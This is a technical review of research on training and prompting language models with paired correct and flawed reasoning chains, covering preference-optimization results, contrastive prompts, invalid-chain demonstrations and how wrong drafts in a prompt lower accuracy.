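*Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (Singh, Su and Howard, 2026) deliberately uses different models to write the correct and flawed chains, for questions that require information from two database tables. GPT-4o writes the correct chains, and Gemini 2.0 Flash checks their answers, which leaves 58% of the chains. Gemini then writes a flawed version of each correct chain in the same layout, with instructions to change numbers, logic or names at each step while keeping the chain believable.

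In one example, the task is to find the total price of products that have a certain attribute and belong to level 8 of a catalogue. Two products have the attribute, but one of them is on level 9. The correct chain checks the levels and answers 687.59. The flawed chain, a near miss in Winston's sense, skips that check, adds both prices and answers 1303.81.

They trained three models on 1,920 such pairs, using DPO and contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a variant of DPO that adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct chain. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four tests.

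| Model | Questions and answers only | Correct chains only | Pairs, DPO | Pairs, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25.0 | 30.5 | 16.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-8B | 23.5 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 28.8 | 21.8 | 33.0 |

Training on the pairs with CPO raises scores by 4 to 11 points over training on correct chains alone, but training on the same pairs with DPO gives two of the three models lower scores than correct chains alone. The choice of loss therefore mattered at least as much as the flawed chains.

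Singh and colleagues also found that using two different models to generate the correct and flawed chains consistently gave better results than using one model for both. They argue that chains from the same model are too similar in style, which makes it harder for the student to tell correct from incorrect logic.

The case for near misses is a reason not to use different models for the correct and flawed chains. If GPT-4o writes every correct chain and Gemini writes every flawed one, authorship reveals the label, as it may have done in HellaSwag. The two sets do differ in more than their mistakes. The flawed chains use 8,064 different tokens, compared with 5,799 for the correct ones, and their median length is 68 tokens, compared with 60.

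Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, show how easily responses from different models can be told apart. They trained models to refuse harmful requests, using pairs that combined a response from GPT-4o with one from the model in training. A simple linear classifier separated the two groups with almost no overlap, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. When both responses came from a single model, the groups overlapped far more and the loss fell much more slowly. The mixed pairs also gave much worse results on refusing harmful requests. On general tests such as ARC, the source of the pairs hardly mattered, so learning to tell the responses apart by their source doesn't always reduce accuracy.

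The comparison by Singh and colleagues can't show whether the benefit comes from the mistakes or the style, because changing the generator changes both. Gemini may make more instructive errors than GPT-4o does. In a fairer test, each model would write the correct chain in half the pairs and the flawed chain in the other half. Knowing which model wrote a chain would then not help predict whether it was correct, and any remaining benefit would have to come from the variety of the errors. The results for Plausible Negative Samples have the same problem, since the model in training writes the correct chains and the generator writes the flawed ones.

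There is also evidence against pairs whose reward-model scores are too close. According to *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a model struggles to learn when the preferred response scores only slightly higher than the rejected one. A good pair can still be close in wording if its chains are far apart in correctness, as the two ticket chains are.

Kim and colleagues come closest to directly comparing sources of wrong chains. Besides collecting the audio model's own wrong attempts, they gave a larger language model the question, the correct chain and a detailed description of the recording, and had it write a wrong chain of the same length and format based on a plausible mishearing. They used the chains in two ways. In fine-tuning on a set of 50,000 questions, the audio model learned to imitate both correct chains and chains that start wrong and are then corrected. In DPO, the wrong chains were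 the rejected responses. The columns show accuracy in percent on three tests of audio understanding.

| Use and source of wrong chains | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no wrong chains | 75.7 | 61.1 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuning, model's own attempts | 72.9 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning, written by a larger model | 74.6 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| DPO, model's own attempts | 77.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
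| DPO, written by a larger model | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

The source of the wrong chains makes practically no difference for DPO. In fine-tuning, using the written chains gives better results on two tests and worse results on the third. Fine-tuning without any wrong chains gives better results than using the written ones on all three.

Kim and colleagues looked for the reason in the token probabilities. Before any training, the audio model gave the tokens of its own wrong attempts a geometric mean probability of about 0.46, compared with 0.08 for the written flawed chains and 0.11 for correct chains. Imitating its own attempts therefore teaches it little and may reinforce its habits. After fine-tuning on correct chains, the probability of its own wrong attempts fell to 0.20, while that of the written flawed chains rose to 0.14, probably because they copy the format of the correct chains. The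 probabilities for the two sources were therefore much closer by the time DPO began, which fits the near tie in the results.

People who listened to the recordings judged 77% of the written chains to be believable mistakes. That figure is unreliable, because two annotators agreed on the same chain only 66% of the time, barely more than chance given how often they said yes. On this evidence, the main advantage of written chains is that there are more of them.

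### Right answers with invalid chains

Most of these methods rely on the final answer to label a chain, but a flawed chain can still reach the right answer, as when the two wrong multiplications in the ticket chain cancel. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) counted how often similar cases occur.

They used iGSM, a generator of artificial school maths problems that records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check every step. In one problem, each manatee in a salt marsh has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). The marsh has 21 manatees, 3 more than the number of ilea per manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. A valid chain adds glands and ilea to find the organs per manatee. A chain that adds manatees and ilea is flawed, but it gets the same answer, 39, because the number of manatees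 and the number of glands per manatee are both 21.

The researchers trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, only on valid chains for problems with up to 15 operations. Then they tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

| Operations | Correct answers | With an invalid chain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

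If a developer sampled this model on the hardest problems and kept every chain with a correct answer, almost a third of the chains in the "correct" half would have invalid reasoning. An arithmetic check wouldn't help, since none of the 750 chains failed on arithmetic. Nearly half failed because the program couldn't parse them or they misused a symbol. Just over half passed every check on the text and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

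The exact shares won't carry over to large models. iGSM does all arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so there are just 23 possible answers and lucky guesses are common. Always answering zero scores about 15%. The trend is more worrying than the shares themselves, because it suggests that answer labels get worse on hard problems, where people most want good chains.

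You also can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it was trained on flawed chains. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in the first tenth of the sentences in each training chain. None of the resulting model's chains passed the check, yet it solved 98.5% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on clean chains.

### Checking the ticket pair

The two ticket chains from the beginning fail some of the checks that follow from the points above, though they look like a good contrastive pair.

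The label comes first. A program should accept 37.5, 37.50 and 75/2 as the same answer, and someone should look at a sample of the rejects to see whether the answer key is right. If a language model does the comparing, the direction of its errors matters. Singh and colleagues audited 57 of Gemini's decisions and found that it had rejected 8 of 27 right answers and accepted 1 of 30 wrong ones. They call this conservative, and for collecting correct chains it is, since only 1 in 20 accepted answers was wrong. But 8 of the 37 rejected answers were right, so anyone who kept the rejects as flawed chains would have mislabelled over a fifth of them. (Singh and colleagues threw them away.)

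To check the steps, a program can recompute each equation, which catches "40 × 1.25 = 48". The cancelling argument contains no equation, so it needs a reader or the completion test that Chen and colleagues use in SPC. A solver finishes the problem eight times from "40 × 1.25 = 50" and eight times from "The two changes cancel". The pair passes if at least six of the completions from the correct step are right and none from the flawed step are. A strong solver may correct the mistake and still reach the right answer, so this test will reject some good pairs.

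The next check is length. The correct chain has 15 words, numbers and symbols in total, and the near miss has 21, a ratio of 1.4. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) discards pairs with a ratio outside 0.6 to 1.5, so it would keep this pair. But if every flawed chain in the dataset were 1.4 times as long as its partner, every pair would pass and the label could still be predicted from length. The average lengths of correct and flawed chains across the whole dataset therefore have to match too.

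The format is worse. The correct chain is made of equations and the near miss has none, so a model could learn to prefer equals signs. Here is the same misconception in the format of the correct chain:

> 40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 − 10 = 40. The ticket costs 40.

The 10 is 25% of the original price. This version has 15 words and symbols, shares its first step with the correct chain, and contains only true equations. Its only mistake is taking the 25% from the wrong price.

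Style is the hardest to check by eye, and Wang and colleagues found that matching average length and removing stray formatting did not fix the problem in their mixed pairs. A classifier trained on some of the chains, without the questions, can test for remaining cues by guessing which of the other chains are flawed. With equal numbers of correct and flawed chains, accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no cue, while 90% means the model in training will probably find one too.

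Even the rewritten ticket chain might fail this test if subtraction appears mostly in flawed chains. Adding a second question, in which the ticket costs 40, rises by 25% and then falls by 10, fixes this. Here "50 − 10 = 40" is correct and "50 × 0.75 = 37.5" is the flawed chain. With both questions in the data, each chain is correct for one question and flawed for the other.

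## Showing a correct and a flawed chain in the prompt

Contrastive prompting grew out of the puzzling finding that ordinary demonstrations work almost as well when their reasoning makes no sense.

### Demonstrations with invalid reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in Wei and colleagues' eight arithmetic demonstrations so that it no longer justified the answer. One demonstration asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct chain adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid chain says the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, which nothing in the question explains, to get 39.

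The researchers tested the demonstrations on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, using 800 grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The model solved 15.4% of the problems when the demonstrations gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid chains, and 39.5% when they included invalid ones. The invalid chains therefore produced nearly three quarters of the improvement that the valid chains did. When the model's final answer was right, its own reasoning was almost always valid, so it wasn't imitating the bad steps.

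Invalid demonstrations hurt newer models even less. The gap between valid and invalid demonstrations shrank from 9 points to 3 on text-davinci-003, the next version, and disappeared on Flan-PaLM, which Google had already trained on chains for arithmetic problems. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid demonstrations on GSM8K. ChatGPT scored 79.2% with them and 77.3% with valid ones, while GPT-4 scored 89.5% with invalid ones and 89.8% with valid ones. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that invalid chains scored slightly lower than valid ones on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of difficult tasks.

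Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned to reason in pretraining, and that the demonstrations mainly show them what kind of text to write. Changing the subject of the chains lowered accuracy far more than breaking their logic. When the chain under the chocolate question was about a woman growing her hair and used numbers that don't occur in the question, text-davinci-002 solved only 11.0% of the problems, fewer than with no chains at all.

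Seven of the eight arithmetic chains in the invalid demonstrations still end in the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that models tolerate bad steps between a question and its correct answer, but not that they tolerate wrong answers. The prompt also didn't label the chains as examples of what to avoid.

### A correct and a wrong explanation

Chia and colleagues added the label. They argue that a prompt with only correct chains gives the model no information about which mistakes to avoid, so each of their demonstrations has a correct explanation and a wrong one. For the ticket, the prompt looks like this:

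> Question: A ticket costs 40. Its price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. What does it cost now?
>
> Explanation: 40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 × 0.75 = 37.5. The ticket costs 37.5.
>
> Wrong explanation: 40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 − 10 = 40. The ticket costs 40.
>
> Question: A coat costs 80. Its price falls by 50% and then rises by 50%. What does it cost now?
>
> Explanation:

The model continues from the last word, ideally with 80 × 0.5 = 40 and 40 × 1.5 = 60. A real prompt would contain several pairs before the new question, preferably ones that resemble it less than the ticket problem resembles the coat problem. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that when a demonstration shares a lot of wording with the new question, models often treat the two as equivalent and copy the steps, and sometimes even the answer.

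Chia and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, using four demonstrations with shuffled chains as the wrong explanations. They took at most 500 questions from each of seven tests. The first five in the table are maths problems. Bamboogle questions require combining two facts, such as who the grandchild of a certain king was, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

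| Test | Answers only | Correct chains | Correct and wrong chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| AQuA | 29.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| GSM-Hard | 11.2 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
| SVAMP | 69.3 | 67.2 | 81.6 |
| ASDiv | 75.8 | 70.8 | 84.4 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 40.8 | 56.8 |
| StrategyQA | 59.4 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The contrastive prompt has the best score on every test, usually by about 10 points or more. But on SVAMP, ASDiv and StrategyQA, the prompt with ordinary chains did worse than the prompt with answers only, which suggests a problem with the ordinary chains prompt. On StrategyQA, the contrastive prompt's gain is 10.4 points over ordinary chains but 6.8 over answers only.

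Other researchers got better results from ordinary chains. *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners* (Yao, 2024) reports 81.0% on SVAMP for GPT-3.5-Turbo with ordinary demonstrations, almost the same as the 81.6% that Chia and colleagues got by adding wrong explanations. On GSM8K, the 77.3% for ChatGPT with valid chains is less than two points below Chia and colleagues' contrastive result, and the 79.2% with unlabelled invalid chains is slightly above it. These comparisons are rough, because the model versions, demonstrations and test questions all differ. Yao's own result for ordinary chains on GSM8K is only 71.1%, much closer to the baseline in the table. Still, a better ordinary prompt might have closed a good part of the gap between the baseline and the contrastive result.

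Chia and colleagues compared five kinds of wrong explanation before settling on shuffled chains. "Numbers" here means numbers and equations in the maths problems and names in Bamboogle.

| Wrong explanation | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 40.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Numbers in the wrong order | 79.6 | 53.6 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 78.8 | 52.8 |
| Numbers from elsewhere | 79.8 | 48.8 |
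| Wording from elsewhere | 80.2 | 49.6 |

Logical errors helped least on both tests. Irrelevant wrong explanations, such as one about somebody's hair under a question about chocolates, helped more. This is the opposite of what Hamdan and Yuret found in training, where the most plausible wrong answers worked best. But it isn't a fair test of near misses, because the "invalid reasoning" here is the kind Wang and colleagues wrote. The chocolate chain with the unexplained 6 isn't a mistake anyone would make, and it ends in the right answer even though the prompt labels it as wrong.

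The contrastive prompt also benefited more than ordinary chains did from self-consistency, where the model writes several chains and the most common answer is chosen. On GSM8K, voting raised the contrastive score from 79.0 to 86.2, but raised the score for ordinary chains only from 69.2 to 71.0. Voting works when the right answer recurs and the wrong ones vary, so the contrastive prompt may have made the model's mistakes less repetitive, though Chia and colleagues don't examine this.

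### Real mistakes, with and without an explanation

A wrong chain shows that there is a mistake somewhere, and the model has to find it. A longer format points it out. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) proposes demonstrations that begin with a chain labelled as wrong, go on to explain the error, and finish with the correct chain. For the ticket:

> Question: A ticket costs 40. Its price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. What does it cost now?
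>
> Wrong solution: The price goes up by 25% and then comes down by 25%. The two changes cancel, so the ticket costs 40.
>
> What went wrong: The fall is 25% of the new price, 50, not the old price, 40, so it is bigger than the rise.
>
> Correct solution: 40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 × 0.75 = 37.5. The ticket costs 37.5.

In that proposal, people write both the wrong chain and the explanation by hand, which takes far more work than any other format here.

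In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) tested whether the explanation helps. They compared three prompts with eight demonstrations each. The first had only correct chains, the second added a wrong chain before each correct one, and the third also added an explanation, written by GPT-4, between the two. The researchers collected real mistakes for the wrong chains by running weaker models on the questions and keeping answers with a wrong final number.

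They tried the prompts on seven models, including Llama 3 70B and four versions of Cohere's Command models, and on four sets of maths problems that range from grade school to competitions. Besides solving new problems, the models had to judge whether an answer was right, correct a wrong answer and, on one of the sets, judge individual steps. That gives 91 comparisons for each pair of prompts.

Wrong chains without explanations beat ordinary chains in 85% of these 91 comparisons, but only 28 of the comparisons involve solving new problems. In those 28, the wrong chains helped in 22 cases, and the average gain was 1.6 points. The average gain was 4.4 points when models corrected a wrong answer and 5.6 points when they judged whole answers. The 1.6-point gain is therefore a better guide than the 85% figure to how much wrong chains help models solve new problems.

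The models also differ widely around this average. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved correctly by the model that the wrong chains helped least and by the one they helped most.

| Problems | Command R, correct only | Command R, with wrong chains | Command R+, correct only | Command R+, with wrong chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 79.9 |
| ASDiv | 77.6 | 70.1 | 81.7 | 85.3 |
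| AQuA | 21.9 | 19.1 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Competition problems | 13.3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 21.1 |

Command R, with 35 billion parameters, got worse on three of the four sets, including a drop of 7.5 points on ASDiv. The larger Command R+ got better on the same three and worse on the fourth. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the weakest model in the study, Amazon's Titan Text G1 Express, improved on all four. Anyone considering this kind of prompt therefore has to test it on the model they plan to use.

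When solving new problems, models shown mistakes with explanations scored 1.9 points lower on average than models shown mistakes without them, and slightly lower than models shown only correct chains. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the explanations, which also make the prompt longer, add unnecessary constraints.

### Asking the model for a wrong answer

Yao's method needs no demonstrations. It adds one sentence to the question:

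> A ticket costs 40. Its price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. What does it cost now? Let's give a correct and a wrong answer.

The model might reply that the correct answer is 37.5, because 40 × 1.25 = 50 and 50 × 0.75 = 37.5. In the same reply, it might give 40 as a wrong answer, with the flawed reasoning that the changes cancel. A program then sends the question and this reply back to the model, followed by "Therefore, the correct answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes the sentence with 37.5. Each question takes two calls to the model.

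Yao reports in the abstract that the added sentence raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9% to 88.8%. The 35.9% baseline comes from a prompt that asks for the answer without any working. GPT-4 scored 90.9% with "Let's think step by step", the usual prompt for getting working without demonstrations. The paper includes several other variants that let readers separate the parts of the gain. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

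| Sentence added for GPT-4 | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| None, answer straight away | 35.9 | 41.3 |
| "Let's give a correct answer." | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer." | 88.8 | 62.2 |
| The same, correct answer first | 89.7 | 58.7 |
| The same, wrong answer first | 86.1 | 69.3 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 90.9 | 70.1 |

On GSM8K, asking only for a correct answer accounts for 40 of the 53 points gained, and also asking for a wrong answer adds the other 13. On AQuA, adding the request for a wrong answer lowers the score by 9.5 points. Yao suggests that on a multiple-choice question, a single correct answer already rules out several wrong ones.

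The text of the flawed chain seems to have contributed little to accuracy on GSM8K, judging by the effect of answer order. When the model writes the correct answer first, the wrong answer cannot influence it. This order still gave 89.7%, nearly 14 points more than asking for a correct answer alone. The model may have written a fuller solution because a wrong one had to follow, or the second call may have corrected some answers, since its prompt contained both. Accuracy was lower with the opposite order, in which the wrong answer could influence the correct one.

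GPT-4 did better with Yao's sentence than with "Let's think step by step" on five of the paper's twelve tests, equally well on one and worse on six. Its best results with Yao's sentence were on commonsense questions, with 83.5% against 78.3% on CommonsenseQA. It did badly with the sentence on tasks that require keeping track of something. In one of them, several people each flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model says whether it is still heads up. GPT-4 got 98.6% of these right with "Let's think step by step" and 33.2% with Yao's sentence, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Yao's sentence doesn't ask for steps, and answers to tasks like these are unreliable when steps are missing.

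The method also relies on the model to label its own answers. Yao checked 240 of GPT-4's replies by hand, half of them to questions it got right. In 112 of the 120 successes, the answer labelled wrong was wrong. In 23 of the 120 failures, the answer labelled wrong was the right one, usually on yes-or-no questions, and in 91 both answers were wrong. Yao also prints GPT-3.5-Turbo's reply to a question about the real distance between two towns on a map. It gave 960 miles as the correct option, calculated 800 miles in the explanation, and then gave 800 as the wrong answer. A model that wrongly cancels equal percentages would likewise present 40 as the correct answer to the ticket question.

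Combining the sentence with ordinary demonstrations raised GPT-4's accuracy from 83.3% to 91.8% on SVAMP, but only from 89.5% to 90.3% on GSM8K, and lowered it by about a point on StrategyQA.

### The same method on newer models

In 2026, Chen and colleagues used Chia and colleagues' contrastive prompting as one of the baselines for CAP-CoT, their own method for rewriting prompts. They ran six tests of maths, logic, knowledge and reading on four models that were newer than GPT-3.5-Turbo, though none was new by 2026. The average score rose from 73.6% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to 75.6% with contrastive prompting on GPT-4o-mini, and from 75.4% to 77.3% on GPT-4o.

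The gain was smaller partly because GPT-4o-mini had fewer mistakes left to fix. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 90.9% to 92.4%, which removed about a sixth of its errors, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain of almost 10 points had removed about a third of its errors. GPT-4o-mini improved most on HotpotQA, by 4.3 points. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from different places. Bamboogle, which has the same kind of question, showed the largest gain in the original study.

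The other two models, Qwen-turbo and DeepSeek-V3, come from different companies and have different ordinary scores on all six tests, but their contrastive scores match to the first decimal on five (92.1, 80.2, 70.1, 71.2 and 58.5). Each score is supposed to be an average over three runs, so five matches are unlikely to be chance, and someone probably copied one row into the other. DeepSeek-V3's contrastive average is also given as 75.3, which is correct for Qwen-turbo's scores, but DeepSeek-V3's own scores average 75.4. The gains of 1.9 points for Qwen-turbo and 1.4 for DeepSeek-V3 should therefore not count as two separate confirmations.

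It is also unclear which baseline Chen and colleagues used. For ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, they cite the paper that introduced "Let's think step by step", a method without demonstrations. If they used that method, the two-point difference includes the benefit of having any demonstrations at all, and the wrong explanations may have contributed less than two points. The difference could also be due to chance.

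### Avoided mistakes, a clearer format or a longer prompt

Wrong chains make the prompt longer, and the added length alone may help. Alazraki and colleagues tested this with a prompt of fourteen correct examples, which is about as long as eight pairs. The pairs still gave better results in over 80% of comparisons, and the researchers conclude that the wrong answers themselves cause the improvement.

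Their figures for solving new problems fit this conclusion less well. The two largest gains from wrong chains were on GSM8K, where Command R+ went from 69.7% to 79.9% and an updated version of it from 75.6% to 86.3%. With fourteen correct examples, the two models reached 77.2% and 85.2%, so most of the improvement didn't require any wrong answers. On ASDiv, the fourteen correct examples did slightly better than the pairs on average over the seven models, at 82.6% against 82.2%, mainly because Command R did badly with the pairs.

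Longer prompts don't always help. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random demonstrations with much longer ones retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68.10% to 26.50%. Using fewer of the long demonstrations, to return the prompt to its earlier length, brought accuracy back to about 68%. The six extra examples therefore probably helped the Command models because of their content, such as new kinds of problem, and not because they made the prompt longer.

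The best explanation for the success of shuffled chains is that they make the format clearer. They contain no instructive mistakes, but labeling one explanation as wrong in a heading shows that the other is meant to be right. This fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion that demonstrations mostly show what kind of text to write, and Yao's finding that merely announcing a wrong answer helps on GSM8K. It would also explain why Chia and colleagues saw such large gains over an ordinary prompt that seems to have worked poorly. A direct test would keep the headings and remove the flawed chains, which none of these studies did with demonstrations.

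If models used the flawed chains to avoid mistakes, realistic errors should help more than nonsense, and explained errors should help more than unexplained ones. In both cases the results were the opposite, although neither comparison is perfect. Models that used the flawed chains this way should also make fewer errors of the kinds shown in the prompt. In their introduction, Chia and colleagues mention a significant reduction in errors, but they don't publish counts by type.

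The evidence for learning from mistakes is stronger when the task is to find mistakes. Alazraki and colleagues had four people rate 300 explanations that models wrote while judging GSM8K answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.68 when the prompt showed only correct chains, 0.98 when it showed pairs of correct and flawed chains, and 1.01 when it showed pairs with explanations. In one case, the answer being judged introduced an unknown number of fish, x, and never solved for it. The model shown only correct chains approved this answer and made up a result of 14 fish, while the model shown pairs pointed out that the final calculation was missing. Part of the advantage may arise because a prompt with only correct chains contains no example of a wrong answer, which gives the model little idea of what to look for.

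## When flawed chains in the prompt lower accuracy, and what to write there instead

In a contrastive prompt, the flawed chains answer other questions, and each is paired with a correct chain. Wrong reasoning also gets into a prompt when a user asks a model to check and improve its own wrong answer, or asks the same question again after the model has failed. The prompt then contains a wrong attempt at the question the model has to answer, which usually makes the next attempt worse.

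### A wrong attempt at the same question

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested this on 11 reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Contextual drag is the paper's term for the tendency of a wrong attempt to lead to similar errors in the next one. The eight tasks covered competition maths, science, general knowledge, reasoning about code and a number puzzle.

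Each model solved the problems from scratch, then again with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. The prompt included instructions to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it and write a correct solution, with permission to reuse sound ideas. For the ticket question, the draft might be "40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 − 10 = 40", with no indication that 40 is wrong.

The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so they were serious attempts. Cheng and colleagues kept only the problems to which these models had given at least two right and two wrong answers, which left ten of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a maths competition. The table shows accuracy in percent on those ten, with 16 attempts at each.

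| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |

With one wrong draft in the prompt, GPT-5 succeeded in 141 of the 160 attempts, compared with 142 without it. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from the same company, fell from 83 successes to 28.

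Cheng and colleagues summarize the usual drop as 10 to 20%, which describes most of the open models on competition maths. Accuracy fell further on other tasks. In the number puzzle, a single draft lowered the accuracy of each of the eight open models by between 20 and 43 percentage points. The reassuring results for GPT-5 and Gemini come only from maths competitions, because the researchers could not afford to run them on the other tasks. GPT-5 still lost about 6 points on the 2025 AIME.

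The choice of problems makes the drops look larger than they would be in everyday use. Starting from scratch, GPT-OSS-20B scores 72.7% on the full 2024 AIME but 51.9% on the ten selected problems. If wrong drafts did no harm on the other twenty, its 34-point loss would shrink to about 11 points over the whole competition. But people mostly ask a model to revise its work on problems it might get wrong, so the selected problems are the relevant test for revision.

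Trying again from the same prompt doesn't remove the effect. Even if a problem counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, GPT-OSS-20B's score on the ten AIME problems falls from 83.1% to 40.0%. Cheng and colleagues also had this model repeatedly revise its own previous answer, and its accuracy gradually declined. When the model instead wrote independent answers and a program picked the most common one, accuracy rose steadily.

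### How much of the draft survives

The lower scores don't show whether the model copies the wrong draft's answer or writes something new that goes wrong in a similar way. To measure the similarity, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

In an invented example, the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the wrong draft is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25 instead of 24. Drawn as a tree, the draft has the plus sign at the top, 6 × 4 on one branch and 3 − 2 on the other. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into another, where each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation. Replacing the plus sign with a times sign gives (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) = 24, at a distance of one. Another solution, 3 × (6 + 4 − 2), takes several changes.

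The models' solutions were closer to the draft when they had seen it than when they started from scratch. This held even when the researchers removed the sentence that allowed models to reuse sound ideas, so the models weren't just following that instruction.

The distances show that drafts shape what the model writes next, but they don't prove that similarity to the drafts causes the lost accuracy. As the example shows, a solution at distance one can be right, and fixing a nearly correct draft is a sensible way to work. Similarity is still a likely explanation, because accuracy drops by 20 points or more in the same puzzle.

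### Drafts marked as wrong

To test whether the models had failed to notice the mistakes, Cheng and colleagues told them several times, in capital letters, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that they must not copy it. The table compares the results on the 2024 AIME with those on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, unmarked draft | AIME, marked wrong | MMLU-Redux, no draft | MMLU-Redux, unmarked draft | MMLU-Redux, marked wrong |
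|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 67.3 | 32.7 | 80.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 56.5 | 23.6 | 64.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 67.6 | 42.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 58.9 | 22.7 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 70.6 | 40.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 61.7 | 27.8 | 66.1 |

Cheng and colleagues stress that labelling the draft does not remove the harm. Across six models and eight tasks, accuracy was lower with a labelled draft than with no draft in 42 of the 48 combinations. But the label usually helped compared with leaving the draft unlabelled, raising accuracy in 39 combinations. Four of the nine exceptions are GPT-OSS-120B on the maths competitions, where the label lowered accuracy by another 9 to 21 points. In the other five, it changed accuracy by about a point at most.

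Five of the six cases in which a marked draft beat no draft are on MMLU-Redux. Its questions are multiple-choice, so the label helps by ruling out one of a few options. In competition maths, learning that the answer isn't 40 barely narrows the possibilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, is also multiple-choice, and all six models did worse on it with a marked draft than without one.

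The label applies only to the final answer, so the model still has to find the step that went wrong. The draft's steps also stay in the prompt and influence every new token despite the warning. In the ticket draft, a model told that 40 is wrong may still start from "50 − 10" and look for the error elsewhere.

Cheng and colleagues then looked only at the responses in which a model had correctly judged an unmarked draft to be wrong. On the ten AIME problems, Nemotron-7B solved 76.0% in these cases, compared with 67.5% from scratch. GPT-OSS-20B solved only 28.5%, compared with 51.9% from scratch. This selection favours the models because it leaves out the attempts in which they missed the mistake. Nemotron-7B's recovery may therefore be partly due to the selection. GPT-OSS-20B did poorly despite this advantage, which is convincing evidence that recognizing a mistake isn't always enough to recover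 from it.

### Repeated mistakes in a conversation

In an ordinary conversation, nobody marks the mistakes. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied two ways that unmarked mistakes enter a conversation in *Pigeonholing*. In one, the model has already given a wrong answer one or more times, and the user asks the same question again without objecting. In the other, the user adds a wrong suggestion to the question, such as "I think the correct answer is 40".

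The maths test used 43 problems about shapes in space. For each problem, the wrong answer was the one the model gave most often, or a random number if the model never got the problem wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No mistake | Two earlier wrong answers | Wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
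| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |

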